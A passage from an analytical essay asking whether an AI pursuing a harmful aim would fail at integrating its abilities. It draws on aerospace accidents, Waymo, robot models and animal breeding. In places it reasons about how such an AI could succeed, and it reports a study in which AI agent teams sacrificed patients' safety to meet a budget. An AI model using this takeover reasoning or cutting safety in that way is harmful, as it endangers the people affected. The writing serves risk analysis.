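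Hora's watches have as many parts as Tempus's, and phone calls interrupt him as often. A sceptic who combines a thousand small chances of failure is describing Tempus's method, but most engineers work like Hora. They test a piece, keep it, and build on it. This method depends on sub-assemblies that still work when joined. The household robot's vision and planning parts were stable in Simon's sense, because neither fell apart when left alone, but they didn't work together.

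The series rule also treats every part as either working or broken. The economist Michael Kremer allowed for mediocre work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named his model after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, killing the seven people on board. In the model, making a product takes n tasks, and qᵢ is the share of the product's full value that remains after someone has done task i. The value of the output is proportional to

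q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If someone does one task at a quality of 0.5, the product loses half its value however well everyone else works. Kremer also assumed that a firm can't replace one good worker with several poor ones.

This seems to favour the integration argument, because an AI that is brilliant at nine tasks and bad at a tenth achieves much less than its average ability suggests. But by the same formula, fixing the tenth task gains more when the other nine are done well. If the other nine are at 0.99, raising the last from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 0.45 to the product. If they are at 0.7, the same improvement adds only 0.02. Kremer used this to explain why firms with skilled workers gain most from hiring another skilled worker. For AI developers, it implies that poor judgement becomes more worth fixing as the other abilities improve, though not necessarily easier to fix.

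### Three failures of interaction

According to Premise 2, good results on each part's own test are weak evidence that the whole system will work. Three accidents in aviation and spaceflight support this.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded less than a minute into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to a navigation unit almost the same as the one on Ariane 4. Some of the unit's software was useful only before launch, but an old Ariane 4 requirement kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number in this software rose above 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit format could hold. The unit detected the error and shut down, as its specification required.

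A backup unit with identical hardware and software had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

The supplier had followed its specification. Ariane's engineers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to its twin. Here a design error shut down two healthy units. Feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data into the real unit would have exposed the problem on the ground. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 decided to use software stand-ins, partly because they considered the units fully tested already.

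NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because of a mix-up over units. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a program on the ground reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, while the navigators' models used newton-seconds, so the models underestimated each firing by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft also fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on its lopsided solar panel. The errors added up over nine months, and the orbiter approached Mars about 170 kilometres too low. NASA later estimated that its path came within 57 kilometres of the planet, but it needed to stay at least 80 kilometres away to survive.

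Unlike the Ariane supplier, the orbiter's programmers violated a written specification that called for metric units. But this one faulty part did not have to destroy the mission. The navigators noticed discrepancies during the spring and summer but reported them only informally, and the team never carried out a possible fifth course correction. Edward Stone, who directed the laboratory in charge of the mission, emphasized "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

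The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the aircraft's horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar sequence on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 killed 157.

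The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing tested for this failure. Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading. The pilots therefore did not experience the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the reading set off in the real cockpits. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond that way. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely.

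The pilots were supposed to be the backup for MCAS, but the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off many other alarms in the cockpit. The accident was in part a common-cause failure, because one fault affected both the software and the pilots. Business Jet Traveler quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that relying on a single sensor had "met all certification requirements".

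These accidents are good evidence that integration is a separate task, but we can't infer much from them about how often it fails, because people hold inquiries only after failures. Engineers could have caught each problem with known methods, by running the real navigation unit in a simulated flight, checking the ground software against its specification, or giving the pilots all the alarms at once.

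### Are such accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought better testing could not prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident in which several small failures combine. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

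The political scientist Scott Sagan gives an example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of American nuclear weapons. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications with the station failed, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the bombs had exploded and destroyed the station, commanders might have mistaken an accident caused by their own safeguard for a Soviet attack.

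Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations used complex and dangerous technology but had remarkably few serious accidents. Their staff reported small errors, checked one another's work, trained constantly and let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency. Fatal airline accidents are also rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in six million.

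Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between the risk to one flight and the risk across the whole fleet. If each flight has a one-in-six-million chance of a fatal accident and there are forty million flights a year, some fatal accidents are almost certain, as Perrow would expect, even though any particular flight is almost certain to arrive. The integration argument depends on a claim about the single case, that an AI attempting large harm would probably fail before finishing. Perrow's claim that accidents will happen eventually doesn't establish this. His theory could even support the opposite worry, because across enough AI systems some rare and disastrous combination of failures becomes likely.

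A better sceptical reply is that an airliner doesn't achieve its safety record alone. Mechanics inspect it, controllers keep other aircraft away from it, and investigators work out what to change in every similar aircraft after a crash. An AI pursuing an aim that people oppose would have to do without most of this help, or provide it for itself while people tried to stop it. Airliners show that complex systems can be extremely reliable when many people want them to succeed.

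In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control and rejects the idea that accidents are mainly chains of component failures. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a regulator, has to keep the system within safe limits. To do this it needs a goal, a way to act, information about what is happening and a sufficiently accurate model of the system. Accidents occur when control is inadequate, often because the controller's model no longer matches reality.

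All three accidents fit this description. Ariane's main computer steered according to an error message, the orbiter's navigators had the wrong figures for its thrusters, and MCAS responded to a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle. In each case a controller acted on false information, and more durable parts would not have helped. Leveson's own examples include Mars Polar Lander, whose sensors and software probably both worked as designed. NASA lost it in December 1999, less than a month after the orbiter's investigators had published recommendations for protecting it. A later inquiry concluded that the lander had probably mistaken the jolt of its legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off its engines about 40 metres above the ground.

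Leveson also argues that reliability and safety are different properties. A factory can run for years without a breakdown while poisoning a river. Similarly, an AI only has to pursue its aim reliably, not safely, to cause large harm. The sceptic's case therefore depends on failures that stop the system, but many of the failures in the safety literature leave it running.

### What reliable integration costs

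Fixing a flaw in how parts are combined can take far more effort than introducing it. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), spent more than 22 months and 60,000 staff hours reviewing the changes to the 737 MAX, and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. The main corrections are easy to describe. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show too steep an angle, and can't move the tail so far that the pilots lose control of the aircraft's pitch. The review also found an extremely unlikely failure of the flight computers that would have required the pilots to react in time, so Boeing added a monitor to detect it.

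Ariane 5 recovered too. Its second flight, in 1997, was a partial failure, but its third succeeded. It flew 117 times before it retired in 2023, with 112 full successes, and launched the James Webb Space Telescope.

Very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show by testing alone that failures occur less than once in a million trials, they would need about three million trials without a failure. Manufacturers can't test a new airliner that much before selling it, so they rely on analysis, on experience with older designs and on what they learn once it is in service. This is a large part of why very high reliability has taken decades to achieve.

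AI developers may get through this faster. They can run thousands of copies of an agent at once and give every copy a correction the same day. Testing that would take an aircraft maker years of flying might take them weeks, if the tests resemble the conditions the agent will meet. Tests of programming often do, because the test environment can be a real computer. It is much harder to rehearse a plan that depends on how governments, companies and millions of people respond over several months. An agent could practise many of the steps separately, as Ariane's engineers did with their navigation units, but the first full trial would be the real attempt.

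## Separate modules or one trained system

The engineers of the Ariane, the Mars orbiter and the 737 MAX decided in advance what each part would pass to the next, and the accidents began where that plan was incomplete or a part departed from it. The household robot's engineers worked the same way. Premise 2, that strong parts do not automatically work well together, is very plausible for such machines. But AI developers increasingly let training determine what the parts pass to one another, so the premise may apply much less to AI agents than to rockets.

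### Five ways to divide up a mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as a huge number of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder activates others that find a block, grasp it and put it on top. Another agent, Wrecker, knocks towers down. Minsky expected such conflicts to be constant, and suggested that a group of agents that can't settle a dispute loses control to another group. Such a system can keep acting while many of its agents conflict or fail.

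Rodney Brooks objected to the usual way of dividing a robot into perception, then a model of the world, then a plan, then movement. This is a series system, so the robot fails if any one stage fails. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), he instead stacked complete behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards places it detects in the distance. A higher layer can override a lower one, but if the higher layer breaks, the lower ones keep working. The drawback is that the layers have no shared picture of the world, which Brooks later found missing in his Roomba and Baxter robots.

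Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, returned to roughly the usual division in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores the predictions, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost. The cost module provides the agent's motivation. LeCun wanted the modules to be differentiable, which means that a training program can calculate how a small change in one module would affect the final cost. Training can therefore adjust the modules together even though the design keeps them separate.

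Eric Drexler doubted that anyone needed to put all the abilities into one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described a world of separate AI services, each with a limited job such as translating text, designing a circuit or training another AI system. People would combine services as needed. The collection could do almost anything without having an aim of its own.

In the fifth design, *end-to-end training*, developers train one network to turn raw input into action instead of designing separate modules and connecting them.

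### How training can write the interface

The household robot spilled a full glass because its vision part output "glass" without indicating whether it was full. Joint training can fix this even if no one notices the omission. A network with three adjustable numbers, or weights, is enough to show how.

Suppose the robot should tip empty glasses over, to load them into a dishwasher, and keep full ones upright. The camera supplies two facts. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a glass in view, and x₂ be 1 if a waterline is visible in it. The vision part sends the arm a single number,

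z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and the arm tilts the glass by a = vz, where 0 is upright and 1 is tipped over. At the start w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and v = 1, so the signal z depends only on whether there is a glass.

1. The robot sees a full glass, so x₁ and x₂ are both 1. This makes z = 1 and a = 1, and the water spills.
2. The training program compares the tilt with the correct one, which is 0, and calculates the error L = ½(a − 0)² = ½.
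3. It then works backwards to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For the arm's weight v the answer is a × z = 1. For the vision part's weight w₂ it is a × v × x₂ = 1, and for w₁ it is also 1.
4. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step of 0.1, v and w₁ fall to 0.9 and w₂ falls to −0.1.

The third step joins the two parts. The formula for the vision part's weight contains v, the arm's weight, so a mistake at the wrist changes what the vision part sends. When the robot next sees an empty glass, it tilts the glass too little, and the same procedure raises v and w₁ again. w₂ doesn't change, because there is no waterline. After many alternating examples, w₂ settles at −w₁. The signal then carries information about fullness, which no engineer specified: a full glass gives z = 0 and stays upright, while an empty one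 gets a full tilt.

Large networks train billions of weights together. Parts trained this way don't need a separate stage of integration, at least in situations like those in the training examples, which is a serious objection to premise 2.

This still leaves a problem in the same small network. The signal z is 0 for both a full glass and an empty counter, so if an engineer later adds a module that counts glasses by reading z, it will miss every full one. Retraining the vision part to help that module may make the arm spill again. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes such hidden dependencies and summarizes them as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also describes systems in which one model learns to correct another's mistakes. Making the model being corrected more accurate can then make the whole system worse, because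 the other model keeps correcting mistakes that no longer occur. The paper is about systems of fairly small models, many of them trained separately. Retraining everything together avoids some of these problems, but the developers then have to test everything again.

If the camera treats an opaque mug of coffee as a glass, no waterline is visible, so x₂ = 0 and the arm tips the mug over as if it were empty. No training example penalised this mistake. End-to-end training fits the parts to one another only in the situations it covers, which moves much of the difficulty from premise 2 to premise 3. It does not help with the robot's other failure, pointing the camera at a clean wall, because if training rewards a tidy picture, better coordination between camera and arm will only make the robot do this sooner.

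### Hanson's modules and titotal's confederations

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that any mind consists largely of specialised parts, however it is built. In *Irreducible Detail*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that human brains, like ordinary software, are clever mainly because they contain "many powerful not-fully-general modules" and use many of them for each task. If most of the value comes from accumulating parts that take a lot of work to build, there may be no simple theory of intelligence that would let one small project suddenly overtake the world.

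Hanson thinks the architecture organising the modules usually matters much less than having more and better modules. If he is right, collecting the modules is slow and joining them is comparatively easy. Sceptics can use this as a reason to expect slow progress, but it counts against premise 2.

Critics reply that a general learning process produces the modules. In literate people, for example, a small region on the left side of the brain responds strongly to written words. Writing is too recent for that region to have evolved for reading, so practice must have specialised it. This matters for integration because modules that develop within one learning process adapt to one another as they form, whereas an engineer who builds a hundred modules separately still has to make them work together.

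titotal, who made the argument from flaws, gave a more practical case for modules in 2023. A manager AI would hand each job to a specialist. Language models at the time were so bad at chess that they often made illegal moves, but one of them could play better than any human by passing the position to the chess program Stockfish. titotal expected specialists to stay cheaper, because their inputs, outputs and training all suit one task, and expected companies to rent them rather than train their own. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) also questions whether generality is desirable in AI, on grounds that include security and how easily people can audit a system.

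Such a confederation might be safer because each module would have only part of the computing power and might perform very badly outside its field. If one module went rogue, the others might work against it. But titotal also warned that a foolish manager with very capable tools could do a lot of damage before people stopped it, and that a manager able to build new modules might improve itself.

AI agents at the end of 2026 partly fit this picture. They call search engines, calculators and other programs, but the language model that manages these tools has become far more capable than titotal's argument suggested. It does much of the coding, mathematics, planning and checking that a confederation would have divided among specialists, and nobody has to connect those abilities afterwards. The tools are still separate, but they exchange text and code with the model. When two of them don't work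 together, the model can often write the missing connection, so the AI now does some of the integration work.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the best test of whether strong parts can work together, because they have to see, predict, plan and act in public for millions of miles while regulators count their crashes. The traditional design is a chain of modules. Localisation works out where the car is. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a list of objects, and tracking follows each object over time. Prediction estimates where the objects will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns it into steering and braking. Faults in the connections between modules can be fatal. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, partly because its software kept changing its label for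 her and discarded its record of her movements each time.

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project in 2009, also started with many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Tesla has gone further by replacing its modular code with an end-to-end design, and the British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that modules were much easier to debug, but that it was very hard to write human values into them as code.

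Waymo's driving system falls between separate modules and one trained system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses sensor data for quick reactions and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the slower component can prompt the car to turn around. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The components exchange learned signals and are trained together, as with the robot's eye and arm. But the system also produces a list of objects and road features that people and other programs can read, and a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

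Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators agreed, because its rivals would then need the years of testing that Waymo has already done.

Waymo's driverless cars have a very good safety record on city streets. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. The analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of fault. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles,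 which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so past results are an uncertain guide to the present system.

Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways, which the human crash rates in its comparison don't include. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incidents in which its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried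 to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused the rides in its other markets too. Waymo says the incidents at the closure caused no injuries or collisions. Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the company's cars had been driving on California highways for years before it offered public rides there.

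Waymo's record on city streets shows that engineers can join perception, prediction, planning and action well enough to outperform people at a difficult task. The freeway incidents support premise 3, because years of practice did not prepare the cars for every work zone and the first correction did not prevent further mistakes. Three cars made the same mistake on the same day, which looks like a common-cause failure, the drawback of running one trained system in every vehicle. The separate safety layer evidently didn't prevent it, possibly because a closed lane can be physically empty, so a collision check would not detect a problem.

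Waymo's safety record, like an airliner's, depends on people as well as the vehicle. Reimer told Sataua that there are many "human components behind the scenes", including remote staff who help when a car has a problem. An AI that people opposed would lack such help, but it could choose a task much less demanding than driving.

### Robots that join vision, language and action

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Vision-language-action models are the closest thing so far to the machine that Brooks thought no one was really trying to build.

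*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) warns that success on familiar tasks is a poor guide to success on new ones. *CogACT2* (2026) shows how poor a guide it is by comparing success rates for models trained only on clean scenes with rates for the same models trained on clean and randomised scenes together.

| Model | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, randomised test | Mixed training, clean test | Mixed training, randomised test |
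|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 47.9% | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| ABot-M0 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Fast-WAM | 77.8% | 1.9% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

When trained only on clean scenes, Fast-WAM scored highest of the three models on clean scenes but was almost useless on randomised ones. Its perception and action worked together only when the scene looked as it had in training. Training on both kinds of scene nearly removed the gap for all three models, but it also made randomised scenes familiar to them. Developers can fix this kind of fragility quickly when they know which kinds of variation to include in training.

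Some models also manage tasks that are new to them. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. It succeeds 57.4% of the time on a benchmark of household tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best, and its largest gain came on combinations of tasks it had never trained on. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that folded a T-shirt with a robot for which the team had no laundry data. It did as well as expert human operators controlling that robot for the first time. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it through the steps. The team could then train a higher-level model on the coaching so that the robot did the task alone.

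π0.7 is less of a single system than it first appears. One model chooses the next step and puts it into words, a second draws a picture of how the scene should look afterwards, and a third turns the words and picture into movement. Within the third, Ai and colleagues deliberately stop errors in the part that generates movements from flowing back into the part that handles vision and language, which learns from a steadier training signal. So even the developers of a leading robot model do not let training adjust everything at once.

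Systems with separate parts can fail badly. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a small trial with six tasks in which the objects always started in the same places, so the robot could tell what to do only from the instruction. The researchers left a vision-language model unchanged and trained an action part to use its output. The robot made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. A better connection between the two parts raised its success rate to 50%, or 40% when the researchers reworded the instructions. The first result is a small example of premise 2, because the information was available in the vision-language model but the action part didn't use it.

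But Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026), in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, got good results from parts that nobody had trained together. In their system, Pigey, a general vision-language model chooses a short step, such as putting the red cup on the plate, and passes it either to a conventional grasp planner or to the robot model π0.5. It checks the result and tries again if the step failed. If the planner reports success but a sensor shows that the gripper is empty, Pigey counts the attempt as a failure. On a simulated benchmark with altered objects, positions and goals, Pigey raised the success rate from 12.8% for the robot model alone to 53.3%, without any retraining. On a real robot, the success rate on tasks that required reasoning rose from almost zero to more than 90%. Pigey made little difference to simple pick-and-place tasks, which the robot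 could already do.

*World Action Planner* (2026) adds something like LeCun's world model to a vision-language planner. On its own, the planner kept knocking a can against a rim and succeeded in 10% of attempts. With a model that predicted the results of its movements, trained on only ten failed attempts in the real setting, it succeeded in 70% of attempts with one can and 60% with another.

These successes came from feedback and a flexible interface. A sentence can convey that a glass is full, which a fixed label such as "glass" can't, and a manager that rechecks the scene after each step can catch much of what the sentence left out. Separate training is therefore much less of an obstacle than premise 2 suggests. But a system that fails nearly half the time on a table-top benchmark is still far from robust.

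### Teams of AI agents

The parts can also be whole agents, and joining them creates problems even when they are identical. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 had sepsis, the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

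Teams sacrificed safety more often than models working alone. When Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, worked in a team, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the programs it wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another kind of team.

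Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation was much weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

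Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task this brought teams back to the single-agent range with every model, but on the news task one model's teams still fell 8 points short. This is better evidence for the researchers' explanation than the statistical analysis, because they changed the team's structure and saw its behaviour improve. They tested only Anthropic's models.

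The study supports premise 2 but gives little reassurance about harm. The teams could still build the program, but they tended to lose the concern for patients that each agent showed when working alone, and their programs cost less to run as a result. A large group of AI copies with a harmful aim, as in Karnofsky's scenario, might lose sight of that aim in the same way. But it could also use the same remedy of appointing a leader and writing down the goal, which takes little engineering.

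## What living organisms show about joining strong parts

An animal's many strong parts evolved together rather than being designed separately. Evolution kept whatever helped the whole animal leave offspring, much as end-to-end training keeps whatever reduces the whole network's error. Biologists can also test premise 2 fairly directly by strengthening one of an animal's abilities, through selective breeding or by altering a gene, and measuring what happens to the rest of the body.

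### Strengthening one ability at a time

The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to learn better. They let flies lay eggs on two fruit jellies, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance. Some hours later they offered both jellies again without the quinine, and raised the next generation from the eggs on the jelly that had never been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more offspring, and after about 15 generations the populations were clearly better at remembering it. But in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki found that the larvae of these flies competed worse when food was short.

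*Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of such experiments, reports that in at least one set of populations, the flies' improvement carried over from learning about jelly to a task with different behaviour, different stimuli and a different sense. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning had lifespans about 15% shorter. They also found that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is unlikely to be an accident of breeding.

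Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains (*Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy*, 2013). Within two generations, the brains differed by 9% relative to body size, and large-brained females did better on a learning task that involved numbers. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and their first broods were 19% smaller.

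Whether a larger brain helped the fish depended on where they lived. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019, *Large brains, short life*) kept descendants of these guppies in safe individual tanks with almost as much food as they could eat. The large-brained fish lived for an average of 1,044 days and the small-brained ones for 1,274. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*) put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams and later added a predatory fish to each. At the end, 50% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no clear difference to male survival, possibly because the large-brained males were also more colourful and so easier for the predator to see.

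Experiments on mice show in more detail how a single change can affect two abilities. The NMDA receptor, a molecule on nerve cells, opens only when a signal arrives from another cell while the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then flows in and sets off changes that can strengthen the connection between the two cells. The current through receptors with a component called NR2B fades three to four times more slowly than the current through the other main version. In 1999 researchers reported that connections strengthened more readily in mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain, and that these mice did better on tests of spatial and fear memory. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) later reported the same effects in rats with extra NR2B.

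The altered mice also had more lasting pain. In *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to injury and inflammation. After an injection of formalin, an irritant, they reacted more strongly than normal mice only in the last phase of the reaction. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* recounts that they were also more sensitive to touch one and three days after receiving a second irritant. The extra NR2B was in two forebrain areas involved in pain as well as in areas involved in memory, and stronger connections have different effects in each.

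This link also appears in animals that have not been genetically engineered. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* (Zhuo, 2009) describes experiments in which inflammation raised the amount of NR2B in one of the animals' pain areas. Drugs that blocked NR2B there reduced the animals' sensitivity.

Other experiments found little or no disadvantage. *What are the costs of learning?* examined wasps bred to learn quickly and found no difference from ordinary wasps in lifespan, fat, size or number of eggs. The wasps gradually lost the ability once selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that the researchers did not measure directly. In *No trade-off between learning ability and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster*, Kolss, Kraaijeveld and colleagues found no conflict between learning and resistance to parasites in flies. In *Collective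 decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, guppies bred for a larger forebrain region escaped a model predator faster, with no loss of accuracy. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory that large brains involve a trade-off with gut size, was wary of applying the first guppy results to other species. She told National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she wanted to see similar work on mammals.

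So strengthening one part often disturbs others, as we would expect from premise 2. But the flies still learned better, the mice still remembered better, and none of the animals stopped functioning. The breeders also selected for only one ability at a time. Breeding flies for both good learning and competitive larvae would be closer to what AI developers do when they train a system on many tasks at once.

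### Why a gain often has a price

More of an ability isn't always better, even for the task it serves. Imagine a bird that eats 100 × (1 − e^(−0.6t)) berries in its first t minutes at a bush, so that the berries get harder to find, and then needs five minutes to reach the next bush. If it leaves each bush after one minute, it averages 7.5 berries a minute over the whole trip. If it leaves after about three minutes, it gets 10.4, and if it stays for ten, only 6.7. The best time to leave is when the current bush yields no more per minute than the trip as a whole. In symbols, if F(t) is the number of berries eaten by time t, F′(t) is the rate at which the bird is eating them at that moment, and T is the travelling time, the best moment t* satisfies

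F′(t*) = F(t*) ÷ (t* + T).

A bird that concentrates better, in the sense of staying longer at one bush, could therefore eat less. Something similar may happen with drugs that improve attention. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance only in volunteers with lower IQs.

Abilities can also compete for a shared supply. Suppose two abilities divide one unit of energy, and each performs at the square root of its share. An even split gives the highest total, with each ability performing at 0.71. A 70–30 split raises one ability by 0.13 and lowers the other by 0.16. An animal that evolution has already brought close to the best compromise will lose more than it gains from such a shift, although a very small shift barely lowers the total. If the supply doubles, both abilities can rise to 1. The trade-off comes from the fixed supply,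 so increasing the supply may remove it.

Human beings have had a limited supply of energy for most of their history. In a chapter on improving the human body, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg write that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and that it accounts for 60% of metabolism in newborns. Walking upright limits the size of the birth canal, which in turn limits the size of a baby's head.

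In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn this reasoning into a test. Anyone who proposes an improvement to the body should explain why evolution hasn't already made it. There are three kinds of good answer.

- Conditions have changed. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but many people today would gladly burn more calories.
- People want something other than what evolution selects for. Contraception reduces the number of offspring, which is exactly why people use it.
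- Evolution couldn't get there. Removing the appendix would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution couldn't shrink it away in small steps. A surgeon can take it out in one.

If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg would suspect a hidden drawback. For example, mice could presumably have evolved to make more NR2B, and the experiments on lasting pain suggest one reason why they didn't.

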